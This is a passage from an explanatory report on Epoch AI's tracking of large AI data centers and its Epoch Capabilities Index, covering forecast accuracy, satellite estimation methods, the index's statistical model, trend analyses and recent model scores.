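At launch, the hub covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, roughly 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch forecast that five of the sites would pass 1 GW of total facility power in 2026. To get the outcomes below, we converted Epoch's later estimates of IT power to total facility power using its own overhead figures.

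| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | January | Around late March |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February | By mid-June |
| Microsoft Fayetteville, Georgia | March (borderline) | Still below |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May | Still below |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | July | November, if the last buildings are running |

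The forecasts of size were more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to lead the world in 2026 with 1.4 million H100 equivalents, and at the end of November it ranked Colossus 2 first with 1.475 million. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, still ranked Colossus 2 second to New Carlisle and estimated its IT power at 946 MW. The current estimate for Colossus 2 is 1,246 MW.

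The first building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin opened on 16 April 2026, though it had been forecast for March. Epoch had expected the whole site to be running by September 2027 with about 5 million H100 equivalents. Microsoft has since replaced its plans for part of the site with nine new buildings, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* page now projects 4.5 million in May 2028. In *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), Epoch projected that the site would use 3.3 GW, but warned that this projection was more speculative than most. The current projection is 2.26 GW for IT equipment, which implies about 2.7 GW in total.

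Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, was also due to reach 5 million H100 equivalents, with a first phase in January 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* page now lists the first capacity for the end of 2028 and 5.2 million H100 equivalents a year later. Three of the buildings already look complete from above, but Epoch expects the site to start running only when its gas-fired power plants are ready. This fits Pilz and colleagues' view that power would be the main constraint.

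Every date in the launch post has slipped. If the errors were random, some sites should have opened early, so the forecasts probably relied too much on the companies' own schedules. This check is limited because it mostly compares Epoch's forecasts with Epoch's later estimates. Company disclosures, including Oracle's statement and a SpaceX filing that gives chip counts and power for Colossus 2, support some of those estimates.

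### Beyond the United States

The hub, now called AI Data Centers, covers 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites held 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The world total is also an estimate, because Epoch derives chip sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

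Most of the sites are American, but the database also includes large ones in Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and China. The threshold is roughly 100 MW in the United States, and Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to get a more balanced picture. The database is useful for comparing individual sites, but it does not update the national shares in the 2025 paper.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the most closely studied Chinese site. The researchers judged whether a building was running by looking for water vapor above its cooling towers and for the colored streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page gives 170 MW of IT power, a cost of $6.4 billion and 81,000 H100 equivalents. That was 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity in early November, and is between 5 and 6 percent using the newer estimate for Colossus 2. Horinger is smaller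 than Colossus 2 and gets only about 40 percent as much computing from each megawatt, because Huawei's chips are less efficient.

Epoch's estimates for Chinese sites can change a great deal when it learns more about the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, on 6 November 2026 it cut its estimate for another Huawei site, Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, while its estimate of the site's power hardly changed. Epoch had assumed that the site used a single type of Huawei chip and now thinks it holds a mixture, including some from Nvidia.

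That revision supports an older doubt about satellite methods. In late 2024, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the supercomputer paper, argued that the number and type of chips and their power use are hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* discusses their argument and defends the images as an independent check on construction and a basis for broad estimates of capacity. Epoch's record on power at Omaha and Abilene is better than the sceptics might have expected, but they were largely right about chips, for which Epoch depends on company disclosures and sales data.

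The Federation's report, whose author had worked on the hub, also notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. Epoch now describes the features it looks for and shows examples, but telling similar equipment apart still takes expertise. At Fairwater, Epoch's researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building. They now estimate 369 MW for the first building.

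Analysts can disagree about which site is the largest. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on about 5,000 facilities, ranked Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus highest in early 2026 and New Carlisle fourth. Epoch listed New Carlisle as the first to reach 1 GW. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) attributes such differences to method. SemiAnalysis groups together campuses linked by fast networks for training, and includes Google sites that also do ordinary cloud work. Epoch counts only AI capacity and usually treats buildings more than 10 kilometers apart as separate sites.

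The grouping explains much of the disagreement over Columbus. Epoch's figures for Google's three sites in that area add up to about 440,000 H100 equivalents for January 2026, close to New Carlisle's 470,000. Epoch's way of counting suits questions about local electricity supply. SemiAnalysis's grouping is more useful for estimating how large a model one company can train, and will become even more useful for this if companies spread their training runs across sites, as Pilz and colleagues expected.

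## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from many benchmarks

Epoch's counts of chips and data centers measure what companies put into AI. Measuring the capabilities of the resulting models is harder because benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models score so close to 100 percent that the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. A harder benchmark lasts longer, but at first good and bad models alike score close to zero on it. No single benchmark can therefore show whether AI progress sped up or slowed down over five years.

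In autumn 2025 Epoch launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. An early version drew on 1,123 results from 147 models and 39 benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to FrontierMath. Epoch ran some of the tests itself and took other results from public leaderboards and developers' reports.

### How the index joins the benchmarks

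The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50 percent. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The logistic function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1.

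Suppose a benchmark, A, has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 140 should score 50 percent, one at 150 should score 73 percent, and one at 170 should score 95 percent. A model at 180 would score only 3 percentage points higher than the one at 170, because the benchmark is nearly saturated.

The slopes of real benchmarks differ a good deal. Epoch AI puts WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, at the same difficulty of 145.4. But a model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, and only about 13 points on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar strength, but it is useful over a narrower range.

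The index can also place a model that was never tested on benchmark A. Suppose the model at 150 was also tested on a harder benchmark, B, and scored 38 percent. If B has the same slope as A, its difficulty must be 155. A newer model that was tested only on B and scored 62 percent then belongs at 160, and the formula predicts that it would score 88 percent on A. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so the result depends on many models that link benchmarks in this way.

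Benchmark scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, on its medium reasoning setting, at 150, with no maximum for the scale.

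### Two changes in 2026

At first Epoch scored each setting of a model separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138 points without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it, while GPT-5 scored very slightly lower on its high setting than on medium. In 2026, as Aigazine reported, Epoch switched to using a model's best result across all settings. This makes the list easier to read, but it probably inflates the scores of models tested in many settings, because the best of several noisy results tends to be too high.

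Epoch also replaced its original estimation method, which found the single set of values that best fit the data, with a Bayesian method that produces a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark. For each model, Epoch publishes the average of these values and a 90 percent interval. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition.

The new method also accounts for some benchmarks being noisier than others, and it includes only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent. Epoch's September 2026 trend analysis still measured uncertainty by refitting the index to resampled data, so Epoch probably switched to the new method after that.

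### The Rosetta Stone paper

In late 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues published the research behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted the same curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Three of the five authors worked at Epoch and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Epoch AI says in its *Overview* of the index that it is an independent product to which Epoch has full rights.

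Google DeepMind funded a method that ranks its own models against its competitors'. Unlike OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, this funding was disclosed on the paper's first page. The code is public, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got the paper's top score.

The paper uses a different scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. Converted to the ECI scale using the two anchor models, the trend is about 13 points a year and the 2028 forecast is about 192.

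Ho and colleagues also translated the forecast into a "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, based on the time a person would need. Their forecast for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be 168-hour weeks. The paper's conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which is 11 such weeks, or nearly a year of ordinary working weeks.

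The forecast simply extends a trend line. According to the paper, the same method would have produced a slightly low forecast in September 2024, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were about to arrive.

For algorithmic progress, the researchers used a second equation:

C = k log F + b

F is the compute used in training, k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. They then measured how fast b rose among the leading models. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

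That figure is very uncertain because the estimate of k rests on only three families of four models each. Using only Meta's LLaMA 2 family gives a factor of four a year, while using only LLaMA 3.1 gives twenty, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

### An alarm for faster progress

Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could give early warning of an intelligence explosion by simulating data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. They fitted a line with one bend to the best models' scores and counted an acceleration as detected if the line became steep enough after the bend. Detection took two to three months with moderate noise and all models accelerating.

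But the method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. Epoch AI's public summary of the paper calls the detection reliable and leaves out these false alarms. The paper itself recommends the method only as a prompt for further investigation.

On real data, the researchers found that progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of their threshold of two. Epoch AI separately analyzed index data up to December 2025 and found that growth rose in the same month, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. The 90 percent interval for the speedup is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

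Epoch linked the change to reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, and the interval for the date of the bend ends in August. The mismatch may arise because the two halves of the fitted line have to meet. The line can't show a sudden jump, so a jump in the data could make it bend too early.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to models with and without reasoning. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The line for reasoning models also starts almost 5 points higher, so they seem to have brought both a jump in scores and faster progress afterward.

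### Can one number describe a model?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. Benchmarks do tend to rank models similarly, which partly supports that choice. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68. However, Epoch AI cautioned that comparing models released years apart inflates these figures, because newer models are better at almost everything.

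Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked at what remains after removing this general improvement. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The main component, general capability, explained about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer but weak in vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

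Scores may rise together because models have one underlying ability that improves everything, or because developers are training many unrelated skills at once to meet customer demand. Claudiness is slight evidence for separate skills. Epoch AI considered developers' heavy spending on specialized training data, including the RL environments that Mechanize sells, to be stronger evidence. If the skills are separate, a high index score is a poor guide to how models will perform on tasks they haven't been trained to do.

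A single scale is even less suited to comparing models with people. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI but hardly better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. In August 2026 outside researchers rebuilt the index with four skills: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The best models beat every human group on scientific knowledge, but human experts still led on abstract reasoning.

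This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. It also needed more assumptions, because only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

Epoch now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and models can rank differently on these than on the overall index. Lee reported overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On the software engineering index, Fable led 167 to 164.

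### Choice of benchmarks and thin data

The index is limited by its benchmarks, which lean toward mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even with no change in the models. Developers may also report only their best results, or train their models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI says its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce selective reporting. It has no comparable remedy for training to the test, which it suspects is more common among models with downloadable weights. If so, the index understates how far these models trail the best closed models.

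The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the related difficulty that models influence the benchmarks. People write new tests around what current models fail at, and developers then work on those tests. Some of the 2024 acceleration could therefore reflect faster progress on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks favor, especially since reasoning models are strongest where answers are easy to check.

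Older and smaller models have few results, partly because Epoch prioritizes testing leading models. This lack of results is why the public index starts in 2023. In the September 2026 data, the 90 percent interval for Meta's small LLaMA-7B, from February 2023, ran from 86 to 103, while the intervals for GPT-5.2 and other recent models spanned only 3 or 4 points. Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

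### What ten points are worth

In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 on the index is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this equality comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

Epoch agrees that a score means nothing by itself, and suggests translating it into benchmark results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130 on the index, got 7 percent on mock math competition problems and 1 percent on FrontierMath. GPT-5, which scores 150, got 87 percent and 25 percent. When the index launched, a 5-point increase also corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a 10-point increase would mean tasks four times as long.

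Neither translation shows whether a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to build its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The links between the internal and public results are sparse, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch's. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic introduced this version when it assessed the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The index suits that purpose because it can compare successive models even when they were tested on different benchmarks. But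 outsiders can't reproduce the scores without the internal benchmarks.

### The latest scores

These are some of the models that set records, with their scores as of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
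| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

A small lead on the index is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. ProPakistani reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro's record score by one point, but the two scores' uncertainty intervals overlap almost entirely.

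In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's previous high of 169. The September trend of 14 points a year implied about 168 for mid-November, with a 90 percent range of 164 to 174. The new record was at the top of that range and well above the score of about 166 implied by the Rosetta Stone paper's slower trend.

Part of the difference may come from revisions to the index, since every score can shift when Epoch adds data or changes its method. GPT-6 Astra had only 166 points in Lee's analysis. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page now gives GPT-5.2 155 points, up from 153.3 in September, and its *Claude Opus 4.5* page shows a rise from 150 to 152. Both pages now list the best score on the index as 173. If revisions raised Fable 5.2's score by as much as GPT-6 Astra's, Fable 5.2 would be about three points above the September trend instead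 of six.
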